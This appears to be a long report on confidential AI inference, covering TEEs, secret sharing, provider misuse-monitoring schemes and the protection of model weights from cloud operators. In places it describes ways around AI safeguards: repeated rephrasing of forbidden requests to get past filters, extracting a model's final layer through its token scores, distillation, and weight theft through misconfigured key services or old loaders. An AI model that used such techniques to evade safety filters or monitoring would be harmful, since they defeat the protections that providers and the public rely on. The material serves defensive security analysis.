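| OpenAI Private Inference | Pilot since 25 November 2026 | Not stated | Attestation, according to OpenAI |
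| Anthropic's confidential inference | Design paper, 2025 | None chosen | Nothing yet |

Until June, Apple ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips, according to Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers*. *OpenPcc* objects that Apple both ran the service and vouched for the hardware, so users had nobody else to rely on if someone inside Apple was dishonest. The version on Google Cloud partly answers this objection, because Intel and NVIDIA certify the chips and Google owns the building. Apple still decides which software may run, according to the news aggregator Particle News, which also describes the rollout as staged.

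Apple Must's *Apple confirms Private Cloud Compute now works on Google's cloud* quotes Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, as saying that the core requirements have not changed. These requirements are that the machines keep nothing after they answer, technology rather than policy enforces the promises, staff get no special access to a running machine, attackers cannot single out a user, and outsiders can inspect the software. Apple also pays up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws.

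Meta's service for WhatsApp also tries to hide who is asking. sysdesign-wiki's *Meta — Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), a summary of Meta's own description, sets out the steps:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the user.
2. It downloads Meta's public encryption keys from another company's servers.
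3. It connects to Meta through a relay that a third company runs. The relay sees the phone's internet address but cannot read the request.
4. It checks the TEE's attestation and opens an encrypted session with it.

The second step is meant to stop Meta from giving one person a distinctive key and using it to recognise that person's requests. Trail of Bits found in its audit that a malicious server could have done this in the version it examined.

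Google's service runs some of the Pixel phones' AI features. *OpenPcc* calls the service's privacy claims difficult to verify, because Google publishes neither the source code nor the compiled programs. The paper is inconsistent about who certifies the hardware. Its text criticises Google for certifying its own machines, but its table gives Google full marks for keeping the operator and the certifier separate. Both descriptions are partly right, since AMD certifies the processors and Google certifies the TPUs.

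Cohere sells its encrypted tier to businesses at the same price as the ordinary one. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) quotes a Cohere director as saying that every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner could not establish whether the hardware is checked for each request or only when the machine starts. A report that first arrives with the answer would, like Phala's receipts, come too late to protect the prompt, which the user has already sent.

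OpenAI's pilot is the newest and smallest of these. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced it on 25 November for a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and responses are encrypted and that OpenAI processes them in isolated hardware with attestation. OpenAI is adding capacity but has given no date for a general release. It has not published a price, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

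### Renting a confidential GPU

A company can also build its own private service on rented machines. Microsoft's Azure has offered confidential virtual machines with H100s since 2024.

Google Cloud offers a wider range of confidential GPU options. In June, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that Hopper GPUs were generally available in Confidential Space, a service that lets several organisations pool data without showing it to one another or to Google. Confidential machines with the smaller RTX PRO 6000 were in preview in every region that has the ordinary version. Google also released free software that encrypts a prompt on the customer's device and decrypts it only inside the TEE, so customers don't have to design that step themselves.

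Lugani and Narjala say that the RTX PRO 6000 machines use "AMD SEV". That name can refer to a family of features or to its first version, which lacked the protection SEV-SNP later added against a hypervisor that alters or rearranges memory. A customer should find out which version the machines use.

Amazon took a different approach, at least until 2025. Its Nitro servers use Amazon's own chips and a hypervisor that gives Amazon's staff no way to log in. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023. Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated environments, could not use a GPU, so a customer running a language model on an Amazon GPU server had to trust Amazon's design for the whole machine, without the separate evidence that a confidential GPU provides.

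### Secret sharing in production

Companies do use secret sharing for simpler tasks. During the Covid pandemic, phones with Apple and Google's exposure-notification system could split health statistics into two shares. One share went to a non-profit, the Internet Security Research Group, and the other to the US National Institutes of Health. Each added up the shares it received, and only the totals were combined. World, a project that scans people's irises to prove that each person is unique, has compared scans using shares held by separate organisations.

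For language models, the published evidence consists of research systems. PUMA uses software from SecretFlow, which is developed by Ant Group, the Chinese company behind Alipay. Nillion produced Fission. The PUMA and Fission papers report benchmarks on test machines, so it remains unclear whether either company runs secret-shared language models for paying customers. Nillion runs its hosted language models, called nilAI, in TEEs.

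*OpenPcc* surveyed six designs for private inference, two of them cryptographic. One combines secret sharing with added noise, and the other uses homomorphic encryption and generates about 0.2 tokens per second. The paper classes both as academic prototypes and says that overhead keeps cryptographic methods out of production. The survey did not cover the whole industry, so it could have missed a small or private deployment.

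The terminology makes such deployments harder to count. Lugani and Narjala describe Confidential Space as enabling "secure multi-party computation", but the parties send their data to a single TEE, which computes on plain values. A count based on that label would misclassify Confidential Space.

### How much traffic TEEs carry

The best public figure comes from OpenRouter, which routes about 25 trillion tokens a day. Miller calculates that providers who use TEEs handle at most 0.5% of these, or 125 billion tokens a day. Phala alone accounted for 0.16% to 0.3% of the total before its OpenRouter traffic stopped in November.

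OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who choose among many providers, often by price. Its figures exclude requests from iPhones to Apple and from WhatsApp to Meta, which could be numerous. They also exclude prompts sent directly to ChatGPT or Claude, which go to ordinary servers. The overall share could therefore be higher or lower than 0.5%, but it is very unlikely to be more than a small minority of the prompts that people send to language models, because OpenAI is still at the pilot stage and Anthropic at the design stage.

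### What zero data retention promises

Businesses that want more privacy usually ask for zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts and responses after processing. The consultancy Convective notes in its buyers' guide, *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, that customers have to qualify for OpenAI's version and should confirm that their account has it.

Many users cannot get zero data retention. OpenAI does not offer it on the Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic normally excludes beta products and its Claude Max subscription. Some features also keep data despite a zero-retention agreement. For example, Anthropic keeps files uploaded for repeated use until the customer deletes them.

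A zero-retention promise is most useful after the model has answered. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said it had never kept the data of customers with zero retention, so the order did not affect them. The promise offers no protection while the model is running, as the thefts Dragos detected in October showed.

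In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days, even when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Staff cannot read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can if an automated system flags something. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

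Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In one technique, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Spies might also spread their work over several accounts. A system that checks each request and then deletes it would miss both.

Customers objected to the change, and Nvidia, Palantir and the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models, according to reports that Kerner cites. Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular and wrote in a risk report that it could pose "real risks to our business success", Axios reports.

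### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system that it says can look for patterns across requests without giving its staff the text. It began introducing the system in phases on 22 September. Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI, gave Axios an example of what it should catch, in which each question could be innocent on its own. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access and what security tools can detect.

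The steps below combine OpenAI's announcement with Convective's summary of the implementation guide.

1. An automated classifier checks each request, as it already did for customers with zero retention.
2. If the classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response.
3. It writes this record to the customer's own cloud storage, where it stays for 30 days. The customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry that says where the record is.
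4. Automated systems examine related records together.
5. If they find a problem, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity. The customer receives the full alert and can share the text with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

Customers can add their own encryption key, and OpenAI's key alone then cannot open a record. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the records itself, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

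Anthropic has followed with a similar scheme, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer's cloud account holds the records, and Anthropic's software scans them for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials. Alerts go straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic designed the scheme with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, and planned to make it broadly available in the autumn. In the meantime, some customers can use its newer models with zero retention.

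Both schemes change who can read stored prompts, but the provider's software still reads them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* makes this objection and adds that neither company had published its exact criteria for unsafe behaviour or an independent audit of its design. It also notes that neither had addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain records from the customer's servers. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper.

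A TEE could make these promises easier to check. If the monitoring program ran inside one, attestation could show that it was the published program, and auditors could confirm that this program releases only a category and a severity. OpenAI's August announcement does not mention trusted hardware, but *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk abstract by Tetali, argues for combining it with monitoring. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems still to solve. Updates are difficult because a misuse classifier has to change whenever attackers change their methods, and each update alters the measurement that customers are supposed to check.

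### Could three servers do the same monitoring?

In principle, the servers could run a classifier on the shares of a prompt, just as they run the language model, and reveal only the resulting category to the provider. This would add fairly little time to an already slow service. BERT-Base is large enough for a simple classifier, and PUMA runs it on 128 tokens in about half a minute, less time than it needs to generate one token with LLaMA-7B.

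Looking for patterns across requests is harder, but the component techniques exist. Each server would keep its shares for 30 days. A 1,000-token conversation takes 16 kilobytes per server, so a million would take 16 gigabytes. To find related conversations, the servers could turn each one into a vector that represents its subject and compare each new vector with all the stored ones. The iris-scan system described earlier does this kind of search. A million dot products need only eight megabytes of traffic from each server. Testing whether each result exceeds a threshold needs far more, roughly 1.1 gigabytes, if each comparison uses about as much traffic as in the drug-binding network.

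A flagged customer could appeal, as under OpenAI's scheme, by asking the servers for the shares of its own conversation and showing the text to the provider.

The servers would also need malicious security, which adds overhead. Under PUMA's semi-honest protocol, one dishonest server could alter the classifier's score to cancel an alert or create a false one.

With either three servers or a TEE, a provider could train a classifier to report whether a prompt mentions a particular person, and would then learn something private from every "yes". Both methods allow the provider to keep the classifier's weights secret, which makes the classifier harder for attackers to evade but also prevents users from finding out what it looks for. Users would therefore need someone independent to inspect it.

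### Reasons for choosing hardware

Providers explain why they want private inference more often than why they chose hardware for it. OpenAI says retention rules conflict with some customers' security obligations. Altman wrote that stronger privacy would make frontier AI useful for more work. The announcements by Google, OpenAI and Cohere described here do not compare TEEs with secret sharing, so the reasons for choosing TEEs are partly inferred.

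**Cost** is the reason with the best evidence. Researchers state it explicitly, including in *OpenPcc*, and the earlier measurements support them. Cohere can offer its encrypted tier at no extra charge, whereas PUMA's network traffic alone would cost several dollars per reply. In a Google advertisement for confidential GPUs, Lugani and Narjala quote Adi Hirschtein of Duality, a company that cryptographers founded to commercialise homomorphic encryption. He says that the GPUs remove the trade-off between protecting sensitive work and "achieving production-grade performance". Although the source is promotional, Duality's use of the GPUs is still informative. Nillion has also published a secret-sharing system, yet it runs its language models in TEEs. Both companies know the cryptography well, so they cannot have made this choice out of ignorance of the alternative.

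Apple and Google accepted secret sharing for the pandemic statistics, where the servers mostly had to add numbers, but chose TEEs for language models. They were evidently willing to split data between independent organisations when the computation was light enough. One case from a public-health emergency is limited evidence, but it suggests that the amount of computation is a likelier reason for choosing TEEs than a general dislike of sharing control.

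**Support for existing models** probably matters less to providers' choice than support for the software around them. Some cryptographic systems require changes to the model, and *OpenPcc* criticises one because its users have to retrain the model first, but PUMA runs published models as they are. A confidential virtual machine can run vLLM or SGLang with little alteration, including the features that serve many users at once. A three-server system needs its own version of each feature, and new protocols whenever a model uses an operation that the old ones don't cover. Agents add another difficulty, because when a model has to search the web or run code, some machine must send those tools a readable request. A program in a TEE can do that directly, but with three servers some party has to combine the shares first.

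Relying on one operator is simpler than coordinating three, though no provider mentioned here gives this as a reason. Three organisations have to agree on contracts, updates and how to handle failures. PUMA also needs all three servers online. If each is unavailable for 0.1% of the year, or about nine hours, and the failures do not overlap, the service is down for about 26 hours.

The large providers accept some dependence on other organisations. Apple and Meta both send requests through relays run by other companies. This hides a user's identity only if the relay's operator does not collude with the provider, and PUMA makes the same kind of assumption about its servers. A relay only forwards encrypted messages, so it costs little to run. Providers seem to object less to relying on independent operators than to the cost and slow speed of running a language model on three operators' servers.

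OpenAI and Anthropic prominently cite **misuse monitoring** to explain how they handle stored prompts. It is only a weak reason to choose TEEs over secret sharing, since three servers could do similar monitoring at a higher price. But it may explain why the privacy of so many prompts still depends on policy. Meta could start with a narrow task, summarising messages, and check the summaries inside the TEE. OpenAI and Anthropic sell general-purpose models that can help with a cyberattack, and both say they need to see patterns over time. OpenAI began introducing its monitoring system two months before it started the Private Inference pilot. It may have wanted another way to detect misuse before hiding prompts from itself, although the shortage of confidential computing capacity could also explain the delay.

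## How are model weights protected when others own the machines?

Developers have used trusted hardware less to protect weights than to protect prompts. Google has offered Gemini on confidential GPUs for customers' own data centres, and Anthropic has helped design a system that would hide a model's weights from the cloud company running it. But the safeguards Anthropic lists for its own models are mostly conventional, such as restricted access and limits on outgoing data.

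### How weights differ from prompts

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, stay in use for months or years, and are worth stealing even for a government, whereas a prompt is usually a few kilobytes and interests few people besides its author. The weights are also stored in many places. For example, Anthropic serves Claude directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and each cloud needs complete copies.

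Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a thief running stolen weights on their own machines would escape the company's monitoring and safeguards, and could question the model about weapons for as long as they liked.

Weights are easier to protect than prompts in one respect, because their owner can run a single service that checks each machine before releasing the decryption key. Hiding prompts depends on huge numbers of users' devices checking attestation correctly, and some of Phala's customers sent prompts without checking anything.

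### Attested key release

A June 2025 white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic includes a reference design for protecting weights on machines that others own. The owner of the weights encrypts them with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key held by a key service, which decrypts data on request but never releases its own keys. The owner can then keep the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key in ordinary cloud storage. Loading the model takes six steps.

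1. The cloud provider's software starts a TEE containing a general-purpose loader and copies the encrypted weights into it.
2. The loader generates a new pair of keys and asks the hardware for an attestation report that includes the public one.
3. It sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key service over an encrypted connection. The messages pass through the host, because the TEE has no other route to the outside.
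4. The key service checks the signature on the report and compares the measurements with those the owner has approved.
5. If they match, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's public key and sends it back.
6. The loader recovers the data key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE. On an H100 server, it then sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

The host carries every message but never gets a key it can use, because the hardware's signature covers the loader's public key.

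The model's owner controls terabytes of data with a key of perhaps 32 bytes and can refuse that key to any new machine, but doing so does not affect machines that have already loaded the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough to exceed the safe limits of some ciphers. AES-GCM, for example, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one message, so an owner would have to split an 810-gigabyte model into at least 12 parts.

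Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a version the company is developing with the open-source project Tinfoil. This version packages the weights as an encrypted container image, a format cloud software already uses to distribute programs. Red Hat calls the attestation "mutual" because the model's owner and the user both check the TEE, though they don't check each other. The work is not part of a supported Red Hat product.

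### Who controls the key service?

The white paper considers three places for the key service.

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Often has built-in support for checking TEEs | The provider, or anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account, could release the key |
| A machine that the owner controls | The cloud provider cannot change the rules for releasing the key | The owner has to build the service, secure its connection and check attestation correctly |
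| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected hardware | Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service may have to run without interruption |

The first option is the most convenient, but it partly defeats the purpose. An intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account at Amazon can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key service's policy to allow their own requests, and decrypt the model without attacking a TEE.

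Attackers can also exploit old software. An owner might retire a loader because of a security flaw but forget to remove its measurement from the approved list. An attacker could then start the old loader, let it obtain the key in the normal way, and use the flaw to steal the weights. An attacker could also steal the weights through a loader in debug mode if the key service accepts it. For especially dangerous models, the white paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

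### The white paper's threat model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host, network and storage. Their paper separates risks that come with the components from risks that the builder introduces. Component risks include processor flaws, forged attestation and malicious code from a supplier. A builder can do little about these except install updates quickly and watch for new attacks. Risks introduced by the builder include badly configured key services and bugs in the loader, which audits and simulated attacks can uncover. The failures of November 2026 were of this second kind.

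The computers where developers write and build the loader are a particularly attractive target, because an attacker who changes the loader there gets code inside the TEE. The paper mentions a 2016 security talk about enclave build tools that were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced them.

Even encrypted weights are worth guarding, because a thief can copy them now and decrypt them later if the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

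The design covers a single accelerator connected to its host, but not the links between accelerators. A leading model needs many accelerators, so a developer using the design would have to secure those links separately.

### What SL4 and SL5 require

The white paper takes its security targets from the American research institute RAND. In RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL3 should hold against criminal groups and insiders. SL4 is meant for state-sponsored groups and other leading hacking organisations. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, SL5 could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most capable groups. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* counts 38 distinct attack methods in the RAND report.

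RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5, where it is available. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it asks for three assurances:

- the TEE includes protection against physical attacks;
- the key that encrypts the weights is generated and stored inside the TEE;
- auditors have checked the code in the TEE to make sure it does not leak the weights, and someone has signed it.

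The first is a problem for every current confidential GPU service, because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what their processors protect against. A developer could try to compensate with guards and locked cages, but would then depend on whoever runs the building. The second effectively requires the third location in the table above.

RAND's recommendation and the white paper are not independent endorsements of the technology, because Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), helped write the RAND report.

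Companies do not publish which security level (SL) they have reached. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is one specialist's estimate, but it is consistent with Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

### What developers say they do

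Anthropic's current standard for its more capable models is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is part of its own scale and separate from RAND's SL3. When Anthropic introduced the standard in May 2025, it described more than 100 new security controls.

- **Limits on outgoing data** make theft slow enough to notice. Two terabytes would take 27 minutes to leave over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second.
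- **Two-party control** means that an employee who needs access to weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.
- **Software allowlists** let only approved programs run on employees' devices.
- **Code review** covers changes to the most sensitive systems, and developers must sign their changes cryptographically.

Cloud partners have to provide equivalent controls, including access approvals, audit logs and protection against their own insiders. Anthropic's list for partners does not mention TEEs.

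Similarly, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes ten notable controls for weights, and none of them is confidential computing. Anthropic removed some details for security reasons, so it could be using TEEs without saying so. But it had little reason to hide the general technique after publishing a design for it.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company was also considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. The study was one of several candidates for ambitious security research. By April, Anthropic had chosen two other projects: a prototype of its main systems under extreme security, including isolated networks, and a way to prove which weights produced an answer.

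Anthropic's roadmap (2026) reported in October that the company had largely completed both projects. It had built test versions of the isolated environments but had not focused on physical security to match, and it planned to run inference in isolated environments soon. The second project checks, on live traffic, that answers come from a particular set of weights. This would help detect an attacker who altered a model, but not one who copied it. Anthropic also added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying machines, because it is building more of its own data centres. It aims to make most of its planned security improvements by July 2027.

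Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, was more positive about TEEs at a confidential computing conference in June 2026. He argued that developers need them to place advanced models in a wide range of data centres while protecting the weights, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026). The article does not report that Anthropic has used TEEs for this purpose.

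OpenAI made a similar case in 2024, when it called for GPUs that keep weights encrypted until they are loaded onto the chip. It presented this as a direction for research and investment, not a description of its own servers. OpenAI now uses attested hardware for some prompts in its Private Inference pilot, but the pilot's announcement concerned customers' data and did not establish how OpenAI protects its weights from the companies that host them.

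**Models in customers' data centres.** A closed model most clearly needs hardware protection when it runs on a customer's premises. In April 2025, Google and NVIDIA announced that customers would be able to run Gemini in their own data centres on Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. NVIDIA said this would protect both the customer's prompts and the model. This is the best public example of a leading developer choosing TEEs to protect its model weights.

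It is also a demanding test for them, because the customer owns the building and can work on the servers undisturbed. Google can choose its customers and sue one that steals from it, but the threat of a lawsuit may deter a bank more than a foreign intelligence agency.

Anthropic protects its models for US national security work differently, by running them in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance and must work from an approved network. The February report does not mention TEEs for these models either.

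### Do cloud companies' staff count as insiders?

In November 2025, Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver. The promise was in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic (2023) introduced to set out the safeguards that increasingly capable models require. The 2025 version said ASL-3 security should protect weights against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams".

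Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Claude in many ordinary data centres. Habryka argues that a senior executive at one of them could order a team to copy the weights, and that skilled people with almost unlimited physical access to the machines could read a running server's memory without much difficulty. Habryka cites the white paper as evidence that data centres do not normally have the necessary protections. If so, Anthropic was not protected against three of the world's largest companies, which also compete with it in AI.

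Clinton replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 to all its cloud environments. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a policy change on 14 May 2025 addressed the complaint. The change excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Previously, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

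The dispute then shifted to who counts as an insider. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, thought the term could reasonably include people at a cloud company. Habryka thought it meant Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas most readers would expect 50 to 100 to be excluded. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights, and said "sophisticated insiders" had seemed to mean people with that authorisation.

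This answer created a new difficulty because, under Karnofsky's reading, a technician who can reach a server but has no permission to see the weights would not be a sophisticated insider. The policy would therefore still promise protection against that technician. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite hard to take the weights, but was not certain, and said the next version of the policy should be clearer.

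Habryka's reading fits the text better. The footnote defining sophisticated insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and the policy lists corporate espionage teams separately. The February 2026 risk report keeps the exclusion but still does not say whether a cloud company's staff are insiders. It says that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

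Karnofsky and Habryka both considered the attack unlikely. Karnofsky doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level. Habryka put the chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. Another participant pointed out that Amazon's Nitro servers give its staff no way to log in, as NCC Group's review had confirmed. That is good protection against an administrator at a keyboard, but Habryka replied that attackers have a long history of breaking into hardware they have unrestricted physical access to.

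Attested key release would only partly answer Habryka's complaint. It would stop an administrator from copying the weights remotely, provided that the TEE was not breached and the cloud company did not control the key service. But the complaint is about people with physical access and an executive's support, who could use the memory attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. Limits on outgoing data would not stop them either, since they could copy the weights to a device and carry it out.

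### What three servers would change

Secret sharing would address this threat more directly. If the owner split the weights among servers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, an Amazon executive who took apart every machine there would find only random-looking numbers. A thief would need to succeed at two of the three companies, whereas now one is enough because each holds complete copies.

However, the owner would have to give shares of the weights to all three operators and trust that no two of them would combine their shares while the model is still valuable.

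Running the service in several regions can expose the weights if the owner reuses the same three summands and a company has different server roles in different regions. For example, if Amazon acts as server 0 in Virginia and server 1 in Ireland, it holds x₀ and x₁ in one place and x₁ and x₂ in the other, which is enough to reconstruct every weight. To prevent this, the owner would have to draw new random numbers for each region or keep each company in the same role.

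No leading developer has publicly said it protects weights this way. The delays and traffic that make the method impractical for prompts apply equally here, and each server would need eight times the memory of an ordinary one.

A model owner could get part of the benefit with little overhead by splitting only the data key. Three organisations could each hold a share of the 32-byte key and release that share only after independently checking the TEE's attestation. An intruder who took over one organisation's account could then no longer decrypt the stored weights. This would not stop an attack on the running machine, because the TEE would hold the whole key and the whole model once it had received enough shares.

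### Copying a model through its answers

Under either approach, a paying customer still sees the model's answers and can use them to train an imitation, a process called distillation. At $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $25,000. The imitation may lack some of the original's abilities, but the customer avoids much of the original's development cost.

Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models on a large scale, according to the news digest *Frontier Model Watch*. A developer can make distillation harder by verifying customers and limiting each one's usage. It may also need to look for patterns in prompts to detect accounts that are working together, which is harder if its own system prevents it from reading them.

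Detailed answers can also reveal some of the weights. A model's last layer multiplies a vector of h numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but every list of scores is a combination of the same h basic lists. An attacker who collects more than h lists can therefore work out h and recover the matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this to two small OpenAI models in 2024 for less than $20, recovering only the last layer of each. OpenAI and Google later restricted the features that the attack used to get information about token scores.

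Some attackers don't need to copy a model because they can use it through someone else's account. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used several models outside their assigned work, but nobody took any weights. One of the models, Mythos Preview, was available this way for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology.

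### Theft before encryption

Training produces weights in readable form, and both methods normally protect them only after that. Neither the TEE nor the three servers can stop a thief from copying the model from the training cluster or an unencrypted backup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these cases outside their design but suggest two ways to deal with them.

The simpler way is for the developer to secure the training machines as well as possible, encrypt the finished weights and destroy the readable copies. But its researchers also need the model to study it and to train its successors, and the developer must protect every copy they keep.

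The other way is to train the model inside TEEs and encrypt it before it leaves them, so that even the developer's staff never have a readable copy. The white paper describes this as suitable for models that need SL4 or SL5. Confidential computing on Hopper GPUs is likely to be slowest for training across many servers.
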